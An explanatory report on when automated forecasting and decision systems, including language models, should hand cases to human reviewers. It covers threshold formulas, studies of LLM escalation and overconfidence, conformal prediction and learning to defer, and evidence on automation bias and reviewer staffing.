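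Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above q, the reviewer's accuracy. If a wrong decision costs $20,000, the bank should escalate whenever p is below 84.75%, which is just under q. At those stakes, a reviewer who is even slightly more reliable than the system is worth the time, though a less reliable one would still make the decision worse.

Shaikh assumes that q is the same for every case, which is unlikely for people. An application that is hard for the software may also be hard for the employee, so the bank should measure q on the cases it actually escalates. Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in workshops. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If the bank's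 reviewers got worse by the same amount, q would fall from 85% to about 74% and the threshold from 60% to 49%, so by late morning no yes/no case would be worth passing to them.

### How language models decide when to escalate

A language model that can act for its user chooses whether to act or hand the decision to a person, even if nobody has given it a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models make this choice, testing a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models.

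The tasks used records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The models escalated most cases in a fifth dataset, which covered ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars and served as a check.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and made a yes/no prediction. It usually got an accuracy signal, a sentence giving how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most conditions used 250 scenarios.

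Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the models differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | About 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
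| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The basic prompt didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. A bank that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, for example, would get a system that acts without escalating much more often.

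The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the signal, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors on particular cases. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

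#### Prompting and training

In the next experiment, the models were told that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, so it was best to escalate whenever the chance of being right was below 75%. Each model's score is how often it made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
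| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. With more reasoning, it predicted better but also escalated less, so it acted too often. Even in its best result, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that wrote out the calculation: read the accuracy from the signal, work out the error rate, multiply it by the relative penalty for an error, and compare the result with the penalty for escalating. The fine-tuned model chose correctly 98.3% to 100% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

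When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the calculation but used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates how well the model decides, because the invented number was good enough for most of the cost ratios tested. If errors cost 20 times as much as escalation, for example, the threshold is 95%, so any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to escalation. At a ratio of four, where the choice depended on the estimate, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

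The training taught the model to use a reliable accuracy figure, but few forecasters have one for each new case. The experiments also don't show how models behave when there are more than two choices or when the costs are uncertain. The tests treat the recorded human decision as the right answer, so the person the model escalates to is right by definition. Only the hotel task resembles ordinary forecasting, where neither the model nor the person can know the outcome yet. The thresholds are specific to each model, so an institution would have to measure them again for the model it uses.

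### Three methods and their guarantees

Researchers have developed several ways to choose which cases a system should decide itself. Each has a mathematical guarantee, but one that assumes new cases resemble the old ones.

#### Selective prediction

The cost of a review is often hard to state, an objection that *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) attributes to El-Yaniv and Wiener. Selective prediction avoids the problem by starting from an error rate that the user can accept. The system ranks its answers by confidence and keeps only those above a cut-off. Developers choose the cut-off using cases with known outcomes, allowing for the possibility that the system did unusually well on those cases by chance.

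In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let a system decline cases on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the system's top five. When the system answered almost 60% of the cases, they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% on those cases. The other 40% or so would go to a person.

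Handing low-confidence decisions to a person works only if the system's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this by adding artificial cloud to satellite images and having 16 models classify them. The models' average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderately heavy cloud, but their confidence fell much less. Setting aside the least-confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clear images but gave almost no improvement under the heaviest cloud. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same pattern on other images, with the gap growing as the data changed more. For this reason, *ShiftGuard* (2026) limits the certificates it offers for this kind of system to data that haven't shifted.

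#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers take cases with known outcomes and score how badly the model's prediction fitted each true answer. For a 90% guarantee, they set a cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new case, the system lists every possible answer that scores below the cut-off. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the list will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average. An institution can then let the system act when the list has one answer and pass the decision to a person when it has several.

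But the 90% doesn't apply to the cases the system keeps. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes/no questions and its lists contain the right answer for 900 of them. If it lists both answers for 200 questions, those 200 lists must contain the right one, so 700 of the 800 single answers are right, which is 87.5%. The average can also hide complete failure on one kind of case. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system could reach 90% by listing the right answer for every familiar case and for none of the unfamiliar ones.

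*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows that COVID-19 caused the guarantee to fail on some supply-chain tasks. Lee trained models for eight tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the next six months, and tested them on later data. The lists were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. On the later data, they did so 99.9% of the time for one task and only 12.4% for another. In the worst cases the lists also got shorter, so a rule that escalates long lists would have sent fewer cases to people when the models were failing.

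A method that adjusts the cut-off as outcomes come in restored much of the coverage, but on one task it did so by listing 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Nearly every case would then have gone to a person, and that person would have learned little from the list.

A software change can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a language model runs in a different configuration from the one used for calibration, and the lists never contain the correct answer. An institution that relies on such a system has to recalibrate it whenever the supplier changes the model.

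#### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes into account who will receive the case, which selective prediction and conformal prediction do not. Developers train two functions together. One predicts the answer, and the other decides whether the model or the expert should give it, based on examples of the expert's past decisions. The system can then keep a case that is hard for the model if the expert would probably do even worse. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis.

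The guarantee here, called consistency, is that with enough data and a flexible enough model, training leads to the best possible division of work between the model and the expert. It doesn't ensure any particular error rate, and it holds only if both the world and the expert stay the same.

Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. On an image-sorting task, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. The experts were simulated, but the changes in their accuracy were taken from real people. Most of the gain remained when the system received no feedback on the expert's answers, so an institution might get much of the benefit just by sending the expert fewer decisions towards the end of a shift.

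The system receives the expert's answers only on cases it escalates. If it stops escalating when the expert gets tired, it will have no new answers to show when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest escalating a case occasionally to check.

Better methods are unlikely to eliminate the problem of distribution shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against every possible shift requires either assuming something about the shift or letting the system decline some cases. Xu and colleagues still list the calibration of LLM forecasters under distribution shift as future work.

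### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

A system can report high confidence and still be wrong, so an institution also needs reasons to escalate that don't depend on the system's estimate of p.

The simplest reason to hand a decision to a person is that an input is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini answered questions about videos. When the researchers cut the number of frames to a third, Gemini's confidence changed only modestly. A flood forecasting system may likewise stay confident after losing its main gauge, so a system should hand over the decision whenever an essential input is missing, if a person has time to respond.

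Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define. A bank could escalate any application with an income or loan size outside the range in its training data. A flood service could call a forecaster whenever the predicted flow nears the record. The trigger should be somewhat below the record because machine-learned weather models tend to underestimate extremes. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests measuring how far a new case lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, but leaves open whether this leads to better decisions.

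General alarms for changed data are less useful for this purpose. In Lee's study, three standard detectors raised alarms on all eight tasks, including one where coverage stayed at 99.9%, and the detectors' results barely predicted how badly each model would fail. With tens of thousands of records, a detector can pick up differences that don't matter. A model's dependence on its most important input was a better warning sign. Models that took more than about 40% of their information from one input were more likely to fail. This measure worked for one family of models but poorly for neural networks, and it needs testing on new data.

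Disagreement between models is a good trigger for human review when their forecasts would lead to different decisions. If a fund pays out above a 50% chance of flooding, and one model gives 60% while another gives 20%, a person should review the case. If they give 60% and 90%, both forecasts lead to the same payment, so a review would add little. Models that share inputs or training data can agree and all be wrong, so agreement shouldn't override the other triggers for review.

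An institution can decide which cases go to a person by the size of the stakes, without estimating p. A bank can send every loan above a certain amount to an employee, and a relief fund can do the same with large payments. The threshold formula supports this as long as the person is more reliable than the system on those cases.

Every extra trigger adds work. If three independent triggers each go off on 5% of cases, about 14% of all cases will go to people.

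### Who answers, and by when

An escalation rule must also specify who gets the case, how long they have, what they may decide, and what happens if they don't answer. Suppose a relief fund's system predicts at 6 a.m. on Monday that a river will flood at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. To move their animals in time, families need the money a day before the flood. Payments take 12 hours to arrive, so the fund must start them by 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves 12 hours for the review.

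The fund should call somebody who can get information that the system doesn't have. A hydrologist who can phone the staff at an upstream gauge may add a lot, while a manager who sees only the system's forecast probably won't. If there are several possible reviewers, the fund can match cases to people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a system that estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case. It uses one model for the whole team, because any one person may have made too few decisions to train a separate model.

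For some questions, the system doesn't need to turn to a person first. In Shaikh's design, a small language model can pass its work to a larger one. *TimeSeek* (2026) proposes that an LLM forecaster choose between answering at once, searching first, and using the current price on a prediction market.

The duty officer needs the authority to approve, refuse, reduce or delay the payment without another signature, at least up to a stated amount. If the officer has to find a director before refusing a payment, the 12 hours may run out first. The message should also give a specific reason for the escalation, such as "the main gauge has stopped reporting" rather than "low confidence", so that the officer knows whom to phone.

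Some calls will go unanswered. If the duty officer and a deputy each answer 90% of calls in time, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1% of calls. If storms also knock out the phone network 2% of the times the system calls, the total rises to about 3%. The fund could give the officer an hour to answer, then call the deputy, then call a second office in another city, and still have most of the day left.

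The fund should also decide in advance what the system does at 6 p.m. if nobody has answered. Without such a rule, the system will probably do nothing, and no money will go out. The right default depends on the reason for the call. If the forecast is sound but close to the trigger, the system can follow the ordinary payment rule. If an input has failed, it should use the next fallback source on its list. While it waits, the system can begin any part of the response that is cheap or reversible, such as preparing the payment list.

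### How many reviewers

The bank can work out its staffing from the same figures as before. It receives 200 applications a day, the system gets 15% of them wrong, a review takes half an hour, and reviewers are right 85% of the time. The system escalates the applications it is least confident about.

How many errors these contain depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested language models on programming and other tasks. In one test, the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence contained half of the errors. If the bank's system does as well, the 40 applications with the lowest confidence contain 15 of the day's 30 errors. This example assumes that 9 of those 15 are among the 20 applications with the lowest confidence.

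| | Escalate 20 a day | Escalate 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 9 | 15 |
| Errors after review | 3 | 6 |
| Saved by preventing errors | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Cost of review | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Net result | $200 saved | $200 lost |
| Reviewers' time | 10 hours | 20 hours |

Escalating 40 applications prevents more errors but costs more than it saves. The system is right on 70% of the second 20 applications, above the 60% threshold, so it should have decided those itself.

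If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the bank needs two people for 20 applications. It shouldn't plan to keep them busy every minute. If applications reach a single reviewer at random times, and reviews average half an hour but vary a lot in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at two hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and nine and a half hours at 95%. The longer wait may be acceptable for a loan, but it would use up most of the flood fund's 12 hours.

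A service with rare but urgent cases needs enough staff to cover every hour, however few cases there are. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness, even if the system refers only one case a month. Having people on call at home costs less, but they take longer to respond.

Handing decisions to people is hardest when many cases become unusual at once. Suppose a recession makes half of the bank's applications unlike the system's training data. The trigger for unfamiliar inputs will send 100 applications a day to two reviewers who can handle 24. On an ordinary busy day, the bank could lower the escalation threshold and let the system decide the cases where its confidence is higher. That would be risky in a recession, because the system's confidence may no longer be a reliable guide to its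 accuracy. The bank can let applicants wait while it brings in more staff, but a flood fund has to train extra reviewers before the monsoon because its decisions can't be delayed.

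## Do people catch the errors passed to them?

Under the escalation formula, passing a case to a person is worthwhile only if that person is right often enough to justify the cost. But a reviewer who has seen the system's answer may simply agree with it. In some studies, staff made good decisions even when the tool was wrong, while in others, experienced specialists followed bad advice on cases they would normally have got right.

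### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The closest thing to a natural test comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

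The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores because live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for parts of a family's history. The failure was silent because the scores still looked plausible. The county told researchers, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen.

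Workers sent 66% of the flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of the cases flagged by mistake. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Those extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

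The researchers suggest some reasons for this. Workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. They also had time to look, and many had learned to judge cases before the tool existed.

A longer analysis by the same team, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), weakened part of the result. It found only 41 cases with a mistaken flag, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between 57% and 66%. The gap also comes from comparing wrongly flagged families with families at higher risk. When the researchers compared them with similar families who had no flag, workers seemed to investigate the wrongly flagged ones more often, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. The difference in investigation rates fell short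 of the team's strict standard for statistical significance, but it may be a sign that workers deferred to the flag when departing from it required a supervisor.

The finding about scores that were too low held up better, but it also has a weakness, because the fault didn't affect cases at random. Families with underestimated scores were at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, so the calls about them may have sounded worse. Workers could have made the right decision from the call alone, without suspecting that the score was wrong. Most of the errors were also small, and only 10% of scores were off by more than five points.

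People can correct single cases without noticing that a tool is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values used to calculate each score, but that workers might then have trusted those values and stopped checking the records.

### Later trials of child-protection tools

Randomised trials have since tested whether such tools improve decisions. Grimon and Mills ran one with 4,681 families in another American county (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. They could consult a risk score for a random set of families, and did so in at least 73% of the decisions about them.

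Children in families with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

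*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also found benefits in a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and were placed in foster care more often, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

A third study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), found a much smaller effect. It compared morning and afternoon meetings in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limit meant that teams could see the score only in the morning. The data covered about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in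 Grimon and Mills's trial, so she had no obvious reason to play down its effects.

These three studies measured whether people decide better with a score than without one. They can't show how often people catch a wrong score, because none of the scores were known to be wrong. A team could make better decisions on average by following accurate scores while still following nearly all the wrong ones.

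### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers usually measure the first kind of error by planting mistakes in the advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

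Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, that group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with correct suggestions, which scored 84.9%. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 20 points. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and because both groups had taken the course, it can't show whether the course reduced the harm from wrong advice.

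People can become more accurate with a model's help and still accept many of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the model's citations seem to have been a poor safeguard against its errors. The physicians resisted 92% of its wrong answers when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the answer, and only 35% when they judged that at least one did. The researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been harder to spot.

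*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, the average gain would be 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8, or about 11.6 points. A hospital that looked only at this average would see a large improvement and miss that its staff were accepting errors.

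Other studies have found much weaker automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a rate of about 7%. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer with harmful effect in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That figure is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. Counting only those cases gives a fairer rate of 10%. The pathologists still did far better than the radiologists did with the mammograms.

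The difference may come partly from who the participants were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts too. The system's first ten suggestions had given them good reason to trust it, and they had no other source to consult about the patient.

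Asking staff how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they check it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### The argument against relying on human oversight

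Many governments allow agencies to use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person has the final say. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind and concluded that most rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively.

The first step in Green's argument is that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's errors. He cites studies in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice, and did no better when the advice came with an explanation. For example, police officers in London who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release.

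Green then argues that if people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to check it makes the algorithm easier to adopt without making it safer. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, despite having had little say in how the system was designed or why the agency bought it. In Green's example, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it merely a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

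He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. He wants them to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. If staff would have to overrule an algorithm constantly, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Later evidence on bail decisions partly supports him. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. A rule that gives every judge the same discretion will therefore mostly give it to judges who use it badly.

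Defenders of human review point to child protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff need the freedom to contradict a tool because technical faults are always possible. Fogliato and colleagues add that people can reduce an algorithm's unfairness. Allegheny workers investigated 62% of the reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the tool had chosen the same number of cases by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points instead of 9. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) also found that the tool alone would have produced larger disparities than the workers did.

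The strongest evidence on this side is Grimon and Mills's trial, though their paper was not written as a reply to Green. They estimate that social workers with the score did better on both child safety and fairness than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this because legal and practical limits ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself.

Green and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. He asks for evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it, and a randomised trial is that kind of evidence. The trial shows that the first step of his argument doesn't hold everywhere. It doesn't address his point about blame, because Grimon and Mills measured what happened to children, not who would have been held responsible for a mistake. A county with different staff, or a bank, also can't assume that it would get the same result.

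### When managers adjust forecasts

Companies have far more experience of overruling software than governments do. Their planners receive a statistical forecast of demand for each product and can change it before anyone orders stock. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain and watched the meetings where managers approved the changes.

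On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food manufacturer changed 91%. The retailer changed only about 8%, but it made more than 26,000 forecasts a week. At the pharmaceutical company, review meetings took about 80 hours of staff time a month.

Outside the retailer, all this work reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The average conceals large differences between kinds of adjustment:

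| Adjustment | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large | Helped |
| Small | Made little difference, and sometimes did harm |
| Downward | Helped more |
| Upward | Helped less, and often went in the wrong direction |

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments helped because managers need courage to make them, and so tend to have a good reason, such as news of a lost customer. Many small adjustments seemed to be tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers change more of the forecasts early in a meeting and accept later ones unchanged when they get tired.

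Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor record of upward adjustments, more than a third of which moved the forecast the wrong way. Suppose the software predicts sales of 600, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The manager has increased the error from about 3% of sales to 12%. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the changes would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend a ban, since some products will sell better than the software predicts.

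At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. This may make the planners' judgment look worse than it was, because they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand rather than the most likely sales. They called both numbers "forecasts". An institution has to know what its reviewers were trying to predict before it can judge them.

These results don't apply directly to warnings, where even a small adjustment matters if it moves the forecast across the threshold for acting. A relief fund that pays out above a 50% chance of flooding should check changes such as 48% to 52% most carefully.

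### What makes review work

The best-supported condition for catching errors is that reviewers have information the system lacks. The Allegheny workers could listen to the call and check the records, and the managers' most useful adjustments probably came from news that wasn't in the sales data. If a reviewer sees only the score and the inputs behind it, a faulty input will distort the score and mislead the reviewer too.

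Fogliato and colleagues report that studies have found mixed results from asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's. The approach seems sensible, but an institution should test it before relying on it.

Reviewers also need enough time, though the evidence doesn't show how much. Older studies found that time pressure can increase reliance on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* found no change in how often automation bias occurred under time pressure, though it may have had too few cases to detect one. It did find some signs that the errors became worse. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had only minutes for each family and still did well, with a team to divide up the searching. Effort may matter as much as time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled data and corrected fewer mistakes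 when each correction took extra work. If accepting a forecast takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call, reviewers will probably accept more bad forecasts.

Reviewers must also have the authority to override the output. The Allegheny flag suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval can discourage correct overrides, but this rests on those 41 cases. Authority alone is not enough. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial were free to ignore its advice, and the bail judges used their freedom mostly to make worse decisions. An institution could give more discretion to reviewers whose overrides have turned out well, provided each has made enough overrides to judge their record.

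Finding out whether a reviewer's overrides improve the results may take a while. On a yes/no decision where both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help if they are right more than half the time. By the formula given earlier for drift alarms, an institution would need about 190 overrides to show reliably that a reviewer who is right 60% of the time does better than chance. At two overrides a week, this would take nearly two years. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, about 20 overrides would be enough.

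Reviewers need feedback on these results too, but they often see only some of them. A judge learns whether a released defendant commits a crime, but never what a detained one would have done if released. A hotline worker may not hear again about a family the county left alone. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to record the reason for every adjustment and to examine large errors afterwards without assigning blame. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed did it effectively. Fildes and Goodwin based their advice on what they observed and did not test whether feedback improves later adjustments.

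*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but doesn't test the idea. There is still a good argument for practice with planted errors. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, she sees a real error about once every two days and may never find out that she missed it. Planting one error each day would triple the number she sees, and her supervisor could tell her the same day whether she caught it.

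Planting errors also measures how well review is working. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%, give or take about 18 points. The errors have to resemble real ones, such as a gauge stuck at a believable level, or the measured rate will be too high. The institution also has to remove them before anyone acts on them, so a hospital would do better to use past or invented patients.

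### Losing the skill

A person who handles only the cases a system passes to them gets less practice than one who handles every case. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. Green cites this as another reason to doubt human oversight.

In a 1998 study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots in highly automated cockpits tended to rely on the automated signals instead of looking for information themselves. Pilots may stop looking long before any of their skills fade, so a pilot who could still fly the plane well by hand may not realise that he needs to.

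People can also learn a system's mistakes. Earlier work by Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's errors after it was gone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples, first with recommendations from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, then without it. In this study, a warning about AI error reduced the carry-over of errors. If the same carry-over happens outside the laboratory, staff who take over when a system fails may repeat the errors they are supposed to correct.

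The Allegheny results may therefore be better than the county could expect today. Many of the workers in the study had decided cases for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't answer that with data that end in December 2017. Dependence on a score doesn't always grow, however. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score had less influence over time.

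People are likely to lose the most practice where the system rarely escalates cases to them. If a relief fund's system escalates one case a month and five officers share the work, each officer decides two or three cases a year. The officers also see only unusual cases, so they may lose their sense of what an ordinary forecast looks like.

On some routine days, the fund could have each officer make a forecast before seeing the system's, then score both against what the river did. This would take perhaps half an hour a week. It would keep the officers in practice at reading the gauges and show whether their forecasts were still good enough to make them worth calling. New officers could practise the same way on past floods, including some that the system forecast wrongly.

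## What records does a forecast need to leave behind?

Suppose a relief fund sends no money before a flood, and families lose their cattle. An investigator has to find out whether the forecast was wrong, arrived late, or reached an officer who refused the payment. The people involved may not remember accurately because they now know the river flooded, so the investigator depends on the records the fund saved beforehand.

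The fund needs to save what the system forecast and when, which data and software it used, what the user saw, and who did what in response. If any of these is missing, different failures become hard to tell apart. Without the inputs, a jammed gauge looks like a bad model, and without a record of what the user saw, an officer who ignored a warning looks the same as one who never received it. In explaining the false ShakeAlert alert, USGS identified a fault at each of five stations, which nobody could have done from the final magnitude alone.

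Here is an invented record for the fund's system, on a day when its main gauge failed:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | River above 12.0 metres at the town gauge on Wednesday 15 July, going by its hourly readings |
| Issued | Monday 13 July, 06:00 |
| Forecast | 56%, with no later changes |
| Inputs | Rainfall forecast from 00:00; town gauge at 05:45; main upstream gauge, last reading 02:40 (copies saved) |
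| Software | River model 4.2, settings file 17 |
| Rules in force | Pay above 50%; call the duty officer if the main gauge is silent |
| What the user saw | Message sent 06:04, opened 06:21: "56% chance of flood on Wednesday. Main gauge has stopped reporting." |
| Decision | Duty officer N. Rahman phoned staff at the upstream gauge at 06:40, learned that the river was rising 8 cm an hour, and approved payment at 07:10 |
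| Action | Payments to 4,200 households, started 07:30, complete 19:15 |
| Outcome (added later) | River peaked at 12.3 metres at 04:00 on Wednesday; squared error 0.19 |

Software can fill in nearly all of this. The officer only has to add what she learned on the phone and why she approved the payment.

### Four documents for different readers

An institution needs several documents, because the record of one forecast won't help a buyer decide whether the system suits her river, and the public can't be expected to read thousands of log entries.

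| Document | Main readers | What they can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system (often a model card) | Buyers, new staff | What the system is for, how it performed in tests, and where not to use it |
| Forecast log | Investigators, people who check calibration | What the system forecast each time, and from what |
| Escalation and override log | Managers, reviewers | Whether people improve the decisions |
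| Incident report | Senior officials, other users, the public | What went wrong, whom it harmed, and what will change |

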